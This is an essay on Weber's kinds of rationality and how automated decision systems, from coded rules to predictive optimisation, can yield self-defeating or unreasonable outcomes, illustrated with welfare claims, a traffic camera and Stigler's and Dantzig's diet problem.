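# Instrumental rationality in automated decision systems, and how the pursuit of efficiency can produce irrational outcomes

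## Weber's kinds of rationality and automated decision systems

Instrumental rationality is the choice of effective means to a given end without examining the end itself. The term comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920), who studied how calculation and written rules spread through Western law, business and government. Social scientists now apply his vocabulary to automated decision systems, which use fixed rules, learned predictions or optimisation to make or largely settle decisions about people. Welfare agencies use them to determine who qualifies for a benefit, lenders to choose borrowers, and some schools to grade essays. Institutions adopt these systems for speed, consistency and low cost. Critics argue that a system can have all three and still defeat the purpose of the institution that runs it. Weber saw a similar conflict in paper-based offices, and his terms distinguish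 several things that people often confuse when they talk about efficiency.

### Rational people and rational institutions

In *Economy and Society*, published after his death, Weber sorted social action into four types. Traditional action follows habit, and affectual action follows feeling. The other two are rational, and the social theorist Jon Elster reproduces Weber's definitions of them in his chapter of *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (edited by Turner, 2000). An instrumentally rational (*zweckrational*) person forms expectations about how things and other people will behave, and uses them as means to ends he has calculated, as a merchant does when he compares suppliers before buying. A value-rational (*wertrational*) person acts out of a conscious belief in the worth of the act itself, "independently of its prospects of success", as a pacifist does when she refuses to fight in a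 war that her refusal cannot stop.

The editor's commentary in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, an English translation of part of the treatise, distinguishes the two by what a person will sacrifice. A value-rational person serves one absolute value whatever must be given up for it, while an instrumentally rational person has several ends and gives up on one when pursuing it does too much harm to the others. Weber's instrumentally rational person therefore compares ends, but writers on administration usually use the term more narrowly, for pursuing an end that comes from outside. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (Mökander and Schroeder, 2024) equates instrumental rationality with the most calculable and efficient way of achieving any given policy objective. The narrow sense suits an office or a computer program, since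 someone else sets its goal.

An example from Elster shows how little this standard covers. A man wants to kill someone and believes he can do it by sticking a pin into a doll. Given that belief, using the pin is rational. An observer can fault the belief because no evidence supports it. Elster adds that the wish to kill may be immoral, but he treats that as a separate question.

Formal and substantive rationality describe institutions such as markets, courts and government offices. Formal rationality means deciding by calculation and general rules, without regard to the particular person. A court is formally rational when its judges consider only the unambiguous, general features of the facts, and a firm is most formally rational when it keeps capital accounts in money. An action is substantively rational to the extent that it serves some set of values, which may be religious, egalitarian,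 feudal or of any other kind. Weber held that science could not show that one set ranked above another, so he considered a practice irrational only from a particular standpoint.

Formal and substantive rationality can conflict, and Weber's main example is economic. Exact accounting depends on stable property, a disciplined workforce and usable prices, which he thought arise only from competition between independent firms. Production then follows what people can pay for, which may be far from what they need. As the editor of *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* points out, nothing guarantees that the resulting distribution of purchasing power will satisfy any particular moral standard. An economy can therefore keep excellent accounts while people go hungry. Weber made a similar point about courts, where formal equality before the law did little for people who owned nothing.

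The two pairs of terms look alike, and many accounts merge them. Elwell, in *The Irrationality Factor (Part 1)*, a teaching page, treats *zweckrational* as another name for formal rationality and *wertrational* as another name for substantive rationality. Elster warns against this. Instrumental and value-rationality belong to individuals, so the same office can employ one clerk who works from duty and another who works for promotion. A formally rational office applies rules to cases, which is different from reasoning from ends to means. Elster compares it to a lottery, which people may adopt because it is an efficient way to decide, although efficiency does not influence the result. A substantively rational institution pursues a public purpose and attends to consequences, whereas the value-rational person disregards them. In that respect, substantive rationality is closer to instrumental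 rationality than to value-rationality.

Kalberg (1980), in *Max Weber's Types of Rationality*, surveyed *Economy and Society* and Weber's essays on the sociology of religion, and found four types of rationality. Practical rationality is the everyday calculation of people who take the world as it is and look after their own interests, as traders and artisans do. Theoretical rationality is the mastery of reality through abstract ideas, as when a theologian makes a doctrine consistent or a scientist frames a hypothesis. Substantive rationality orders conduct by a cluster of values, and Kalberg's examples include friendship, Calvinism and socialism. Formal rationality is calculation according to rules that apply to everybody. Kalberg blames much of the later confusion on Weber, who never set out the scheme in one place and often wrote "rational" without specifying which kind he meant.

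Kalberg roots substantive rationality in the human capacity for value-rational action and describes formal rationality as means-end calculation legitimated by general rules. Elster denies that formal rationality rests on means-end reasoning. Elster's distinction is more useful for studying software, although Kalberg covered far more of Weber's work and Elster says he is not a Weber scholar. A program that checks whether a claimant is over 65 and has less than a certain sum in the bank only applies a rule, while one that picks out the claimants who will cost an agency least pursues a goal. Both disregard the particular person, but only the second is instrumental as well as formal.

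### Bureaucracy

Bureaucracy is formal rationality in an organisation. Weber describes its features in the chapter *Bureaucracy* (English edition, 1968). Laws or regulations define the duties of each office. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and citizens can appeal a lower office's decision to a higher one through a set procedure. Officials have specialised training, work full time, keep written files and follow general rules that a newcomer can learn. An agency with authority over a matter may regulate it only through general rules, not through a separate command for each case. Weber contrasts this with older forms of government, in which rulers settled affairs by granting privileges and favours to individuals.

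Weber described the result as business conducted "without regard for persons", meaning according to calculable rules. He applied the same phrase to the market, where buyers are treated according to their money rather than their family. He thought calculable rules were more important to modern bureaucracy than disregard of persons. The rules make officials precise, fast and consistent, and he wrote that a fully developed bureaucracy compares with other organisations "exactly as does the machine with the non-mechanical modes of production".

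Weber was praising an ideal type, his term for a model in which people conform perfectly to a pattern that real people follow only in part. Kalberg notes that Weber knew about red tape and was comparing bureaucracy with feudal and patriarchal administration, which could not approach its efficiency. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, traces the use of "bureaucracy" for old-fashioned government offices in general to Weber's readers, not to Weber himself. Weber also conceded, in a parenthesis, that a bureaucratic apparatus creates obstacles to handling each case in the way that best suits it, but he then set the subject aside.

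In Weber's account, the chief benefit of rules is equal treatment. When officials apply them properly, rank, charm and friends in the office don't change the outcome, and people no longer depend on a superior's favour. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, add a democratic benefit. Elected legislators can trust predictable officials to carry out what they have enacted, and outsiders can see whether the officials do so. Officials give up some freedom to act on their own convictions, and in return they carry little blame for decisions that comply with the rules.

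Weber also feared where this led. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, first published in 1904 and 1905, he wrote that the Puritans had chosen to work in a calling but their descendants had to. Care for worldly goods, which one Puritan preacher had wanted the faithful to wear like a light cloak, had become a *stahlhartes Gehäuse*. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons made the phrase famous with his 1930 translation, "iron cage", although some scholars now prefer "shell as hard as steel", which is closer to the German. Weber was describing the modern economic order, into which everyone is born, and later writers extended the image to bureaucracy. Mökander and Schroeder take it to mean inescapable structures that reduce individual autonomy. They think a reader need not share Weber's gloom, because a well-run state can also leave people freer in their private lives.

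### Three forms of automated decision

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, argues that organisations, rather than individuals acting alone, usually decide on hiring, credit and college admission. They use formal procedures and several people in prescribed roles, partly to restrain the whims of individuals. The chapter therefore rejects the comparison that defenders of decision software often make with a human mind, which is also opaque and biased. Software in these fields takes over from an office, so Weber's model is a better starting point than the psychology of judgement.

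The chapter distinguishes three forms of automation by where the decision rule comes from. In the simplest, people have already written the rule, and programmers translate it into code. Many agencies check eligibility for benefits this way, and employers use it to reject applicants who lack a minimum qualification. This form does not use machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from examples. The program applies the same rule every time, so its decisions are consistent. But programmers make mistakes in translating the rule, and where a policy is vague they have to decide what it means, which amounts to making policy without the authority to do so.

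Other decisions have rested on informal judgement that nobody wrote down. For these, developers can collect past cases and the decisions people made, then train a program to reproduce those decisions. Essay grading is the standard example. Earlier engineers tried to write out experts' reasoning by hand, and failed partly because experts cannot always explain how they reason. Learning from examples avoids that difficulty, and can also reduce differences between teachers' grading. But the program may arrive at similar grades for different reasons. If good essays tend to contain sophisticated words, a program can agree with teachers quite often by rewarding vocabulary, without checking whether the argument is coherent or the facts are right. It can also copy the teachers' prejudices while appearing objective.

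In the most ambitious form, which the textbook chapter calls predictive optimization, the institution chooses an outcome to predict, known as the target. A computer then works out from past records which facts predict the target and how much weight each should have, without starting from a written rule or from past decisions. A college might predict the grades that applicants would earn and admit those with the highest forecasts. A lender might predict repayment. The computer automates the making of the rule, and a human official could still apply the rule by hand.

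An agency turns a prediction into a decision by setting a threshold. Let *s* be a program's estimate of the probability that a claimant needs help, given what the agency knows about her. The agency makes an award when *s* is at least some number *t*. If the agency has a limited number of places, that number determines *t*. Otherwise *t* should depend on how bad the agency considers each kind of mistake. Suppose that a needless award does harm *a* and a wrongful refusal does harm *b*. An award then has the lower expected harm when (1 − *s*)*a* is less than *sb*, or equivalently when *s* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). An agency that considers a wrongful refusal four times as bad as a needless award should therefore set its threshold at 0.2. The agency can estimate *s* from its records, but it has to choose *a* and *b* by judging what matters.

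These forms deal with different complaints about human officials. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* draws on the work of Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who distinguish two senses in which a decision can be arbitrary. It may be inconsistent, so that similar people receive different answers, or it may follow a rule that has no good reason behind it, however steadily officials apply it. The textbook's example of the second is a coach who always picks a running team by the colour of the runners' shoes. In Weber's terms, the coach's procedure is formally rational but serves no purpose the team could have. Coded rules and imitation of past decisions can make decisions consistent, but they keep whatever reasons, if any, the original practice had. Prediction is meant to supply a reason as well, since a fact counts only so far as it helps to forecast the target. That is an advantage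 if the target is a fair measure of what the institution wants. Decision-makers then argue about which target to choose instead of which criteria to use.

### Automating a decision and optimising a policy

Mökander and Schroeder also distinguish automating tasks from optimising policy. A tax authority automates a task when it uses a program to calculate what each person owes under existing law. Officials who deal directly with the public used to do such work, and they always had some latitude. Mökander and Schroeder cite an argument by Sparks and Jayaram that removing this latitude makes citizens freer, because they then depend less on the arbitrary will of individual officials. Weber makes a similar argument for impersonal rules.

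An authority optimises when it uses software to change the law's own settings. People choose an objective, such as lower economic inequality. The system gathers data on how taxpayers respond, tests changes, and adjusts the policy towards the objective as results come in. Governments already claim to base policy on evidence, and such a system would do so continuously and on a large scale. Mökander and Schroeder caution against overstating the difference, since a single project may involve both activities and both extend the same long process of rationalisation.

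Even so, automation under fixed law and optimisation correspond to different kinds of rationality, which is why it helps to keep Weber's terms separate. Automation under fixed law strengthens formal rationality because it removes exceptions. Optimisation strengthens instrumental rationality because it treats the rule as a means to the objective, to be replaced whenever another rule would do better. A complaint that a program faithfully applies a foolish rule therefore differs from a complaint that a program pursues a narrow objective too well, even if the person affected feels much the same about both.

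### One claim, on paper and in software

In a hypothetical case, an eighty-year-old woman who has had a stroke applies for a publicly funded carer. The law provides one to anyone who needs "substantial help with daily living".

In a paper-based office, the law determines who may apply, which office hears the claim, what test it uses and where the claimant can appeal, all before she writes her letter. After she applies, an official opens a file. An assessor visits, asks questions and writes down what seems relevant, which may include something that no form mentions, such as a staircase or a daughter who is about to move away. The official then decides whether these facts amount to a need for substantial help, records the reasons and signs. Although the law sets the test in advance, it does not settle how the test applies to this claimant or list every fact that could matter.

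Suppose the agency now codes its rules. Somebody has to turn "substantial help" into questions, points and a minimum score, and that person's interpretation applies to every later claimant. The assessor fills in the fields provided. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a real system for allocating state-paid carers in which an assessor entered "none" in the field for foot problems because the person was an amputee. The entry was accurate, but it left out the most important fact about the person's legs. Coding therefore fixes which facts can count and how much weight each has, as well as the test itself. It can also determine what records are kept. Schmitz and Bryson observe that digital systems are not guaranteed to produce the records that accountability requires, or to store them safely. Staff in the paper office created the file as part of their work, whereas software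 designers decide beforehand what a later reviewer will be able to see and whether an appeal can change the result.

If the agency instead trains a program on ten thousand old claims, nobody has to define "substantial help". The woman gets the answer that earlier officials would probably have given to a person with her entries. Their habits, good and bad, up to the date the data end become the standard. An official in the paper office might have come to judge strokes differently after talking to a doctor, but the program's answers will stay the same until somebody retrains it on new decisions.

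To use a predictive system, the agency must choose an outcome to predict, such as admission to a nursing home within a year. The statutory phrase then no longer figures in the decision. The woman's ability to wash herself matters only to the extent that difficulty washing was associated with admission among earlier claimants. The agency chooses the outcome that stands for need, the records from which the program learns and the threshold for an award, but the program derives the weight of each of her circumstances from those records.

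In an optimising system, even less of the rule is fixed in advance. The agency sets an objective, such as the fewest nursing-home admissions for a given budget, and the software revises the questions, the threshold and the hours of care as results arrive. The agency can now calculate more than Weber's officials could, but the woman may be able to calculate less. A neighbour in the same condition who applied in March may have had a different answer from the one she gets in June, so she cannot work out from his case what to expect in hers. The rules of the paper office made its conduct calculable for both the government and the citizen, whereas constant optimisation can keep a policy calculable for the government while making it unpredictable for the citizen.

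## What it means to call an outcome irrational

Officials can call a constantly revised policy rational while claimants call it irrational. On Weber's view, both descriptions are defensible because nothing is irrational in itself, only from a particular standpoint. In a note he added to *The Protestant Ethic* in 1920 (translated by Kalberg), he gave the example of a hedonist, for whom every ascetic way of life is irrational, no matter how methodically the ascetic follows it.

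### Weber's difficulty

Weber (1905), in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, gives the example of a farm worker who mowed two and a half acres a day at one mark an acre. His employer raised the rate to one and a quarter marks, hoping that he would mow more. He could easily have mowed three acres and earned three and three-quarter marks, but he mowed only two, which brought in his usual two and a half. This looks like a perverse response to the incentive if the goal is to get the harvest in before it rains, but the mower had correctly calculated how much he needed to work to live as before.

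Weber also applied the point to the pursuit of profit. Benjamin Franklin advised his readers to account for every shilling and every idle hour. Weber read him as saying that the highest good was to earn more and more money while avoiding all spontaneous enjoyment of life. Weber thought that goal was "absolutely irrational" from the standpoint of a person's own happiness, although Franklin's careful businessman rarely makes an error in pursuing it.

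A defender of automated decisions has a strong objection to calling their outcomes irrational. Suppose a welfare agency wants to apply its rules accurately at the lowest administrative cost, and its program does so. A critic calls the result irrational because the program ignores hardship that the rules do not list. She ranks mercy above economy and equal treatment, which the agency puts first, but she has found no mistake in its reasoning. The agency could just as fairly call her irrational, since exceptions for sympathetic claimants undermine equal treatment. If no science can rank the two sets of values, calling the result irrational only expresses disapproval and falsely suggests that the agency has miscalculated. The critic would be more honest if she dropped the word and argued openly for her values.

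In Weber's view, the critic cannot appeal to general agreement about what welfare is for. His 1904 essay *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* lists poor relief, factory inspection and employment exchanges among the fields where people seem to agree about ends and to argue only about means. He thought this agreement was an illusion that disappears once debate moves from particular relief measures to wider social policy. He also held that a middle course is scientifically no truer than the most extreme party ideals, so the critic cannot win by proposing a compromise between economy and mercy.

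For Weber, an investigator can nevertheless criticise a decision by establishing whether the means suits the end and whether the end makes sense in the circumstances. He can predict side effects, and so tell a decision-maker which other values she would sacrifice to achieve her end. He can also test whether her ideals are consistent and identify the ultimate standards she must hold if she is logical. He cannot tell her how to weigh the results. That choice is her responsibility, and even doing nothing favours some values over others.

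Many social scientists now reject Weber's demand to keep value judgements out of their science. Hammersley (2017) thinks that most of their reasons rest on misconceptions, and that nobody has solved the problems that arise when sociologists make moral judgements. Since the dispute remains open, Weber's limits are best used as a demanding test for complaints. People with very different values can accept a complaint that passes. If it fails, it may still be right, but the critic has to state and defend a moral premise.

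### Four senses of "irrational"

A system is *self-defeating* when it serves its institution's stated aim worse than some available alternative would, including the practice it replaced. If a hospital installs booking software to shorten waiting times and patients then wait longer because of it, the software is self-defeating. One bad result does not show that a system is self-defeating, since every procedure fails some people and the alternatives might have failed more. This criticism passes Weber's test because it judges the means only against the institution's own aim. Someone who opposes all welfare benefits can still see that a benefits program fails to pay eligible people.

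The difficulty is identifying the aim. Institutions often announce several aims, or vague ones, and may care more about one they do not announce. If an agency says it wants to help everyone who qualifies but mainly wants to spend less, a program that wrongly refuses people may serve its actual aim. A critic can then use Weber's test of consistency to insist that the agency either change the program or stop professing the stated aim, but she cannot use it to show that the agency ought to keep that aim.

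An outcome can be self-defeating even when nobody reasoned badly. Elster distinguishes rationality as success from rationality as acting for good reasons, and thinks Weber confused the two. He illustrates the difference with Kip Viscusi's work on smoking. Smokers and non-smokers both tend to exaggerate the dangers, but smokers also play them down to suit themselves. This partly cancels the exaggeration, so smokers' beliefs are closer to the truth than non-smokers' without being more rational. The reverse can happen when a department tests software carefully, has good grounds for buying it and still gets a bad result. The outcome is irrational judged by the department's own aim, although the decision to buy was sound.

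An outcome is *unreasonable towards the person* when the institution cannot justify it to her with reasons that take account of the relevant facts about her. The amputee whose assessor entered "none" under foot problems would have this complaint if the entry led to fewer hours of care. The institution could not answer her by showing that the program applied its rule correctly, or that it does well over thousands of claims. Her complaint rests on the moral premise that an institution owes each person a decision that fits her circumstances, which somebody who values uniform rules above everything else can reject. Where a statute requires officials to consider individual circumstances, a critic can appeal to the statute instead, but she is then holding the agency to its own declared aim.

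A system makes a *false saving* when the institution saves less than other people lose in total as a result. Suppose an office saves ten minutes of staff time on each claim by making claimants find and upload their own records, which takes each of them two hours. Over a thousand claims, the staff save about 167 hours and the claimants lose 2,000.

That arithmetic holds whatever one thinks of welfare, so the complaint passes Weber's test when the costs are comparable. It assumes that a claimant's hour counts as much as an official's. A private firm that cares only about its own accounts can reject that assumption, and the arrangement may be rational for the firm. A public agency that claims to act for the whole public can hardly do the same, since the claimants belong to that public. Some costs have no common unit. If the office saves staff hours by frightening or humiliating people, one must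 first decide how much fear an hour is worth, a judgment Weber left to the person who had to act.

A system *excludes other values* when it achieves its aim at the expense of something the aim omits, such as privacy, variety or kindness. An investigator can describe the sacrifice, and Weber considered such descriptions one of the most important services of technical criticism. The investigator cannot prove in the same way that the sacrifice is too great, because that judgment needs a moral premise about what matters more, and Weber's objection applies in full to such premises.

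The same facts can support different complaints, depending on the stated aim. Elwell describes a mechanical tomato harvester that dropped the fruit into a wagon at fifteen miles an hour. Engineers and plant specialists developed a tomato that could survive the impact. Thousands of pickers lost their jobs, many growers who could not run the machine economically sold their farms, and tomatoes became less tender and lost taste. If the aim was a year-round supply of tomatoes, the harvester succeeded, but it harmed the people who lost their jobs and sacrificed taste, which the aim did not include.

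Elwell also cites the writer Wendell Berry, who says the American land-grant colleges were founded to preserve agriculture and rural life. Their agriculture departments pursued productivity above all else, and Elwell argues that they destroyed the farmers they existed to help. The rise in productivity was self-defeating when measured against the colleges' founding purpose. Elwell does not weigh these losses against what consumers gained from a larger supply, so his examples illustrate the complaints but do not show that the losses outweighed the gains.

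### Rules that become ends

The American sociologist Robert Merton explained how an efficient office can become self-defeating. He thought Weber had dealt almost exclusively with what bureaucracy achieves, and in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957) he examined its limitations.

An office works only if its staff follow the rules reliably, so it encourages devotion to procedure and rewards compliance with pensions, rising pay and promotion by seniority. This devotion is often stronger than the work requires, as an engineer designs a bridge to carry more than its expected load. Officials then come to value the rules for their own sake and lose sight of the purpose, which Merton called the displacement of goals. When an unforeseen case arises, they cannot easily adapt. Merton concluded that the features that make an office efficient in general make it inefficient in specific instances.

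His extreme example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years' continuous residence. American officials ruled that he had broken the period by going to Antarctica with Byrd's expedition, even though he had travelled on an American-flagged ship to a region that Americans had explored, occupied and claimed. The naturalization bureau answered that it had no authority to treat the region as American soil, because that was an international question.

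This is a strong case against the bureau by the standard of reasonable treatment, but a weaker example of self-defeat. The bureau had a sensible reason for caution, since a clerk who settled the ownership of part of Antarctica would have far exceeded his authority. Merton does not discuss the purpose of the residence requirement, so his account doesn't show whether the ruling defeated that purpose. He also relies on illustrations rather than counts, which show how displacement can happen but not how often, and strict rules may still be the best policy overall.

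Merton explains clients' complaints separately. Officials sort people into categories, while the person at the counter is convinced that her problem has special features. At the Greenwich Employment Exchange, unemployed workers who came for their insurance payments resented the clerks' impersonal and sometimes harsh manner. They complained of unreasonable treatment, and that complaint could arise even in an office that paid everyone correctly and on time.

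Merton's earlier article *Social Structure and Anomie* contrasts attachment to procedure with the opposite extreme, in which people focus so exclusively on a goal that they will use any technically effective means. Automated systems can fail in either way. Coded rules may still apply after they stop serving their purpose, and an optimiser with a single objective may use any means that its designers did not rule out. Programs lack the motives in Merton's psychological explanation, such as protecting a pension or taking pride in a craft, so that explanation applies to the people who commission and run the programs.

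### Ritzer's "irrationality of rationality"

In *The McDonaldization of Society*, the sociologist George Ritzer (1983) proposed the fast-food restaurant as the model of rationalization in place of Weber's bureaucracy. He identified five features of a rationalized society: efficiency, predictability, an emphasis on quantity, the replacement of people with machines, and control. University administrators emphasize quantity, for example, when they average students' ratings because good teaching is hard to assess. A lenient teacher of an easy course may then score higher than a rigorous teacher of a difficult one.

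Ritzer used "the irrationality of rationality" in a narrow sense and a broad one. In the narrow sense, it means the inefficiency and unpredictability that seemingly rational systems often produce. This is self-defeat, and the teaching scores are an example if the university wants good teaching. In the broad sense, it means all the negative effects of rationalization, including all four complaints. The second sense is too broad to be useful. Every human arrangement has some bad effects, so under this definition no finding could count against the thesis that rational systems have irrational results.

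Using a single label can also lead critics to misidentify what is wrong. Ritzer cites the Nazi concentration camps as an example of goal displacement because, he argues, the officers focused so closely on efficiency that they lost sight of the camps' ultimate purpose, the murder of millions. But Merton's term refers to means that come to obstruct an end, and the camps' efficient means served their monstrous end. A critic who condemns that end relies on a moral premise and has no reason to present it as a point about efficiency.

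Ritzer also says he will pay little attention to the gains from rationalization, because schools and the mass media already discuss them. He therefore cannot show that the losses are greater. According to a University of Missouri–St. Louis summary of his later book, also called *The McDonaldization of Society*, the process has brought benefits such as variety, round-the-clock banking and often faster service. A family that buys frozen dinners to free up its evenings has traded some flavour for time. Anyone who calls that choice irrational because he prefers home cooking faces the objection that Weber's argument supports.

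Ritzer's claim about causes is also unclear. He writes that the irrationality is not an inherent part of rationalization but is "a seemingly inevitable byproduct". Both statements could be true if some outside pressure, such as competition to cut costs, accompanied rationalization everywhere. That pressure would then be the cause of the irrationality, and a society that relieved it could have the efficiency without the harm.

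### Reasoning about ends

Max Horkheimer, a philosopher and sociologist who helped found the Frankfurt School of critical theory, rejected the assumption behind Weber's objection. *Eclipse of Reason* (Horkheimer, 1947) distinguishes subjective from objective reason. Subjective reason is the ability to calculate probabilities and so choose the right means to a given end. It is almost the same as instrumental rationality in the narrow sense. His earlier essay *End of Reason* observes that modern war requires subjective reason as much as business does.

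Objective reason is a feature of the world as well as of the mind. Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists supposed that reality has a rational order in which human aims have their place. A life was reasonable to the extent that it fit that order. A person who chose excellent means could therefore still be unreasonable if the end was wrong.

Horkheimer thought that subjective reason had gradually destroyed the belief that an aim can be reasonable in itself. Philosophers first used subjective reason to discredit superstition, and eventually they regarded this belief as another delusion. People still pursued justice, equality and tolerance, but they could no longer say that these were more rational than their opposites. Horkheimer included Weber in this development because even Weber's substantive rationality gives no way to choose rationally between ends. On Horkheimer's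 view, a system that achieves a bad aim fails by the standard of reason itself. This is the strongest version of the complaint about excluded values, since a defender of the system could not dismiss it as a difference of taste.

Horkheimer describes the loss of objective reason more convincingly than he remedies it. He warns that, without objective reason, no rational argument can restrain a powerful group that would benefit from dictatorship. Even if true, this shows only that belief in objective reason would be useful, and usefulness is the test he attributes to subjective reason. The older philosophers also disagreed about how to rank human purposes, so a critic of an automated system would still have to decide whose ranking to apply. Horkheimer's discussion of Bertrand Russell suggests that condemnation may not need such a ranking. Russell held that ethical judgements have no property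 like truth, yet insisted that he would see what is horrible as horrible. Horkheimer admired this inconsistency, but it can equally be taken as evidence that people condemn cruelty firmly without a theory of objective ends.

Other objections concern *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which Horkheimer wrote with Theodor Adorno. Its chapter *The Concept of Enlightenment* states that "Enlightenment is totalitarian". If reason itself leads to domination, a critic has no rational basis for objecting to domination. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas called the work "the darkest book of all", and Ethical Politics' *The Roots of Critical Theory* asks whether the book's sweeping philosophy of history discredits even Horkheimer's earlier writing.

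The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) defends Horkheimer and Adorno on the ground that they wanted to prepare for "a positive conception of enlightenment". It also quotes Adorno's view that modern society has too little rationality, because it has developed calculable means of domination at the expense of a rational human order. This answers the charge that they were hostile to reason, but it does not explain how people who disagree would recognise a rational human order, which is the central issue in Weber's objection.

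Habermas proposed a way to criticise ends without assuming a fixed order of purposes. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he argued that calculation is only one use of reason. People also reason when they try to reach an understanding. One person makes a claim, another asks for grounds, and both accept the better argument. They can examine claims about what is right this way, as well as claims of fact. In later work, he held that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a reasoned discussion.

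By Habermas's standard, an automated decision fails when the institution has no reason for it that the person affected could accept, setting aside her wish for a different result. The standard provides a way to test complaints of unreasonable treatment, and discussing the reasons with those affected lets them raise values that the system's designers left out. It still needs the moral premise that each person's agreement matters, but people who disagree about religion or economics can share that premise without agreeing on a complete ranking of values. Deciding what people "could" accept is difficult. Agencies rarely hold the discussion, and an official who only imagines it may wrongly assume that claimants would agree with him. People may also accept a rule in general and object to what it does in their own case.

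### An invented case: the ambulance and the red light

In a hypothetical case, a camera at a junction photographs a car crossing the stop line two seconds after the light turns red. Software reads the number plate and sends the driver a fine. She had moved forward to let an ambulance pass, but the ambulance is not in the photograph.

The clearest complaint is that the fine is unreasonable towards her. She entered the junction on red to make way for an ambulance, a purpose almost everybody approves of, and the software took no account of it. The city could still try to justify the fine. If cars that enter on red often cause crashes, it might forbid this even for an ambulance, and argue that she would accept the rule herself when crossing on green. The dispute would then be about whether her reason should count, which measuring the camera's accuracy would not settle.

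Whether the system is self-defeating depends on its aim and on how other drivers react. Suppose the city installed the camera to save lives. If fatal crashes become rarer and nothing else changes, one mistaken fine does not defeat the purpose. If drivers hear about such fines and stop making way for ambulances, and the resulting delays kill more people than the camera saves, the system is self-defeating. Someone with no sympathy for this driver could collect the figures and reach the same conclusion. If instead the city's only declared aim is to fine every car that crosses on red, the system has succeeded.

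Suppose that the software issues 10,000 fines a year and saves an officer five minutes on each, or about 833 hours in all. Each appeal against a mistaken fine takes the driver three hours and an official one hour. The saving is false if there are more than 208 of these appeals a year, about two for every hundred fines. A driver who pays a mistaken fine without contesting it has also received an unreasonable decision, but she adds almost nothing to the hours lost, because her payment transfers money to the city and takes very little time.

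Finally, suppose deaths fall, ambulances get through and appeals are rare. A critic may still dislike a city where drivers look for a camera before they help a stranger. She is defending a value that is not part of the city's aim, and she must argue that it is worth some loss of safety or money. She may also ask the city to cancel this driver's fine. An appeal could do that and correct the unreasonable result, but each appeal would add four hours of work.

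## Measurable targets that stand in for the real aim

The city in that example wants fewer deaths, but its camera records only cars that cross on red. Crossings on red are a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the real aim. Most automated decision systems need a proxy, because a computer cannot maximise safety, health or learning until somebody has turned it into a number. The system may then improve the number while serving the aim worse than another method would, which makes it self-defeating.

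### The diet problem

In *The Cost of Subsistence*, the economist George Stigler (1945) looked for the cheapest diet that would keep a person healthy. Researchers had recommended many "low-cost" diets, but as far as he knew, nobody had calculated the minimum cost of the nutrients they considered adequate. He started with the prices of 77 foods and the recommended amounts of nine nutrients, counting calories as one.

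Let *c*ᵢ be the price of a unit of food *i*, and *x*ᵢ the number of units a person buys. Let *a*ᵢⱼ be the amount of nutrient *j* in a unit of food *i*, and *b*ⱼ the minimum that the person needs. The problem is then to

minimise *c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + … + *c*₇₇*x*₇₇

subject to *a*₁ⱼ*x*₁ + *a*₂ⱼ*x*₂ + … + *a*₇₇ⱼ*x*₇₇ ≥ *b*ⱼ for each of the nine nutrients, with no *x*ᵢ below zero.

The first line is the objective and the rest are constraints. Mathematicians call this a linear program because doubling the amount of a food doubles both its cost and its nutrients.

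Stigler had no exact method for finding the cheapest diet. He eliminated foods that others could replace more cheaply, then experimented with the remainder. His diet for a year consisted of 370 pounds of wheat flour, 285 pounds of dried navy beans, 111 pounds of cabbage, 23 pounds of spinach and 57 cans of evaporated milk. It cost $39.93 at 1939 prices. Two years after he published it, the mathematician George Dantzig needed a test for the simplex method, his new procedure for solving linear programs. Dantzig (1990) recalled in *The Diet Problem* that nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days on Stigler's data and found that the cheapest diet cost $39.69, 24 cents less than Stigler's.

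The diets that professional dietitians recommended cost two or three times as much as Stigler's. Stigler, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, explained that dietitians also considered taste, variety and the prestige of different foods. He did not expect anybody to live on flour and beans, and wrote that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". His diet was a good answer to the question he had asked, and would defeat the purpose only if someone adopted it to feed people well.

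A smaller example from the NEOS Guide, a reference site on optimisation, shows how such a calculation can disregard variety. The only foods are corn, milk and bread, with a limit of ten servings each. The cheapest diet that supplies enough calories and vitamin A has ten servings of milk, ten of bread and about two of corn, at $3.15. If the limit on milk and bread rises to eleven servings each, the cost falls to $2.99 and the diet no longer includes corn. A person might well pay sixteen cents more to keep a third food in the diet, but the calculation minimises only the price.

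Dantzig later tried the method on himself. In the early 1950s his doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to have a computer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, plan his meals. He complained that diets left people hungry, so he had the program maximise fullness rather than minimise cost. He measured fullness as the weight of the food minus the weight of its water. He limited himself to fewer than 1,500 calories a day and entered data on more than 500 foods.

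The first menu looked odd but edible, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data source listed vinegar as a weak acid that contained no water, so its whole weight counted as filling. He decided vinegar was not a food and removed it. The next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He dissolved four in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit out the brine. The nutritional requirements set no upper limit on salt because, his doctor explained, most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig set a maximum of three cubes a day, which he remembered as the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming.

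The program's next menu included two pounds of bran a day. His wife, Anne, doubted that he would make it to the hospital if he ate that much, and limited him to a couple of cupfuls. The following menu was almost identical, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead of the bran. Anne ended the experiment and put him on her own diet, based partly on ideas from the menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

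The program chose vinegar because of an error in the data, and bouillon because it lacked a limit that nobody had thought worth writing down. In both cases it correctly solved the problem as Dantzig had stated it. A cook knows without being told that soup can be too salty, but the program needed an explicit limit. If a designer leaves something out of both the objective and the constraints, the program will sacrifice any amount of it for the smallest gain in the objective. Each correction excluded only one absurd food, and the program then chose the next best, which could be absurd for much the same reason.

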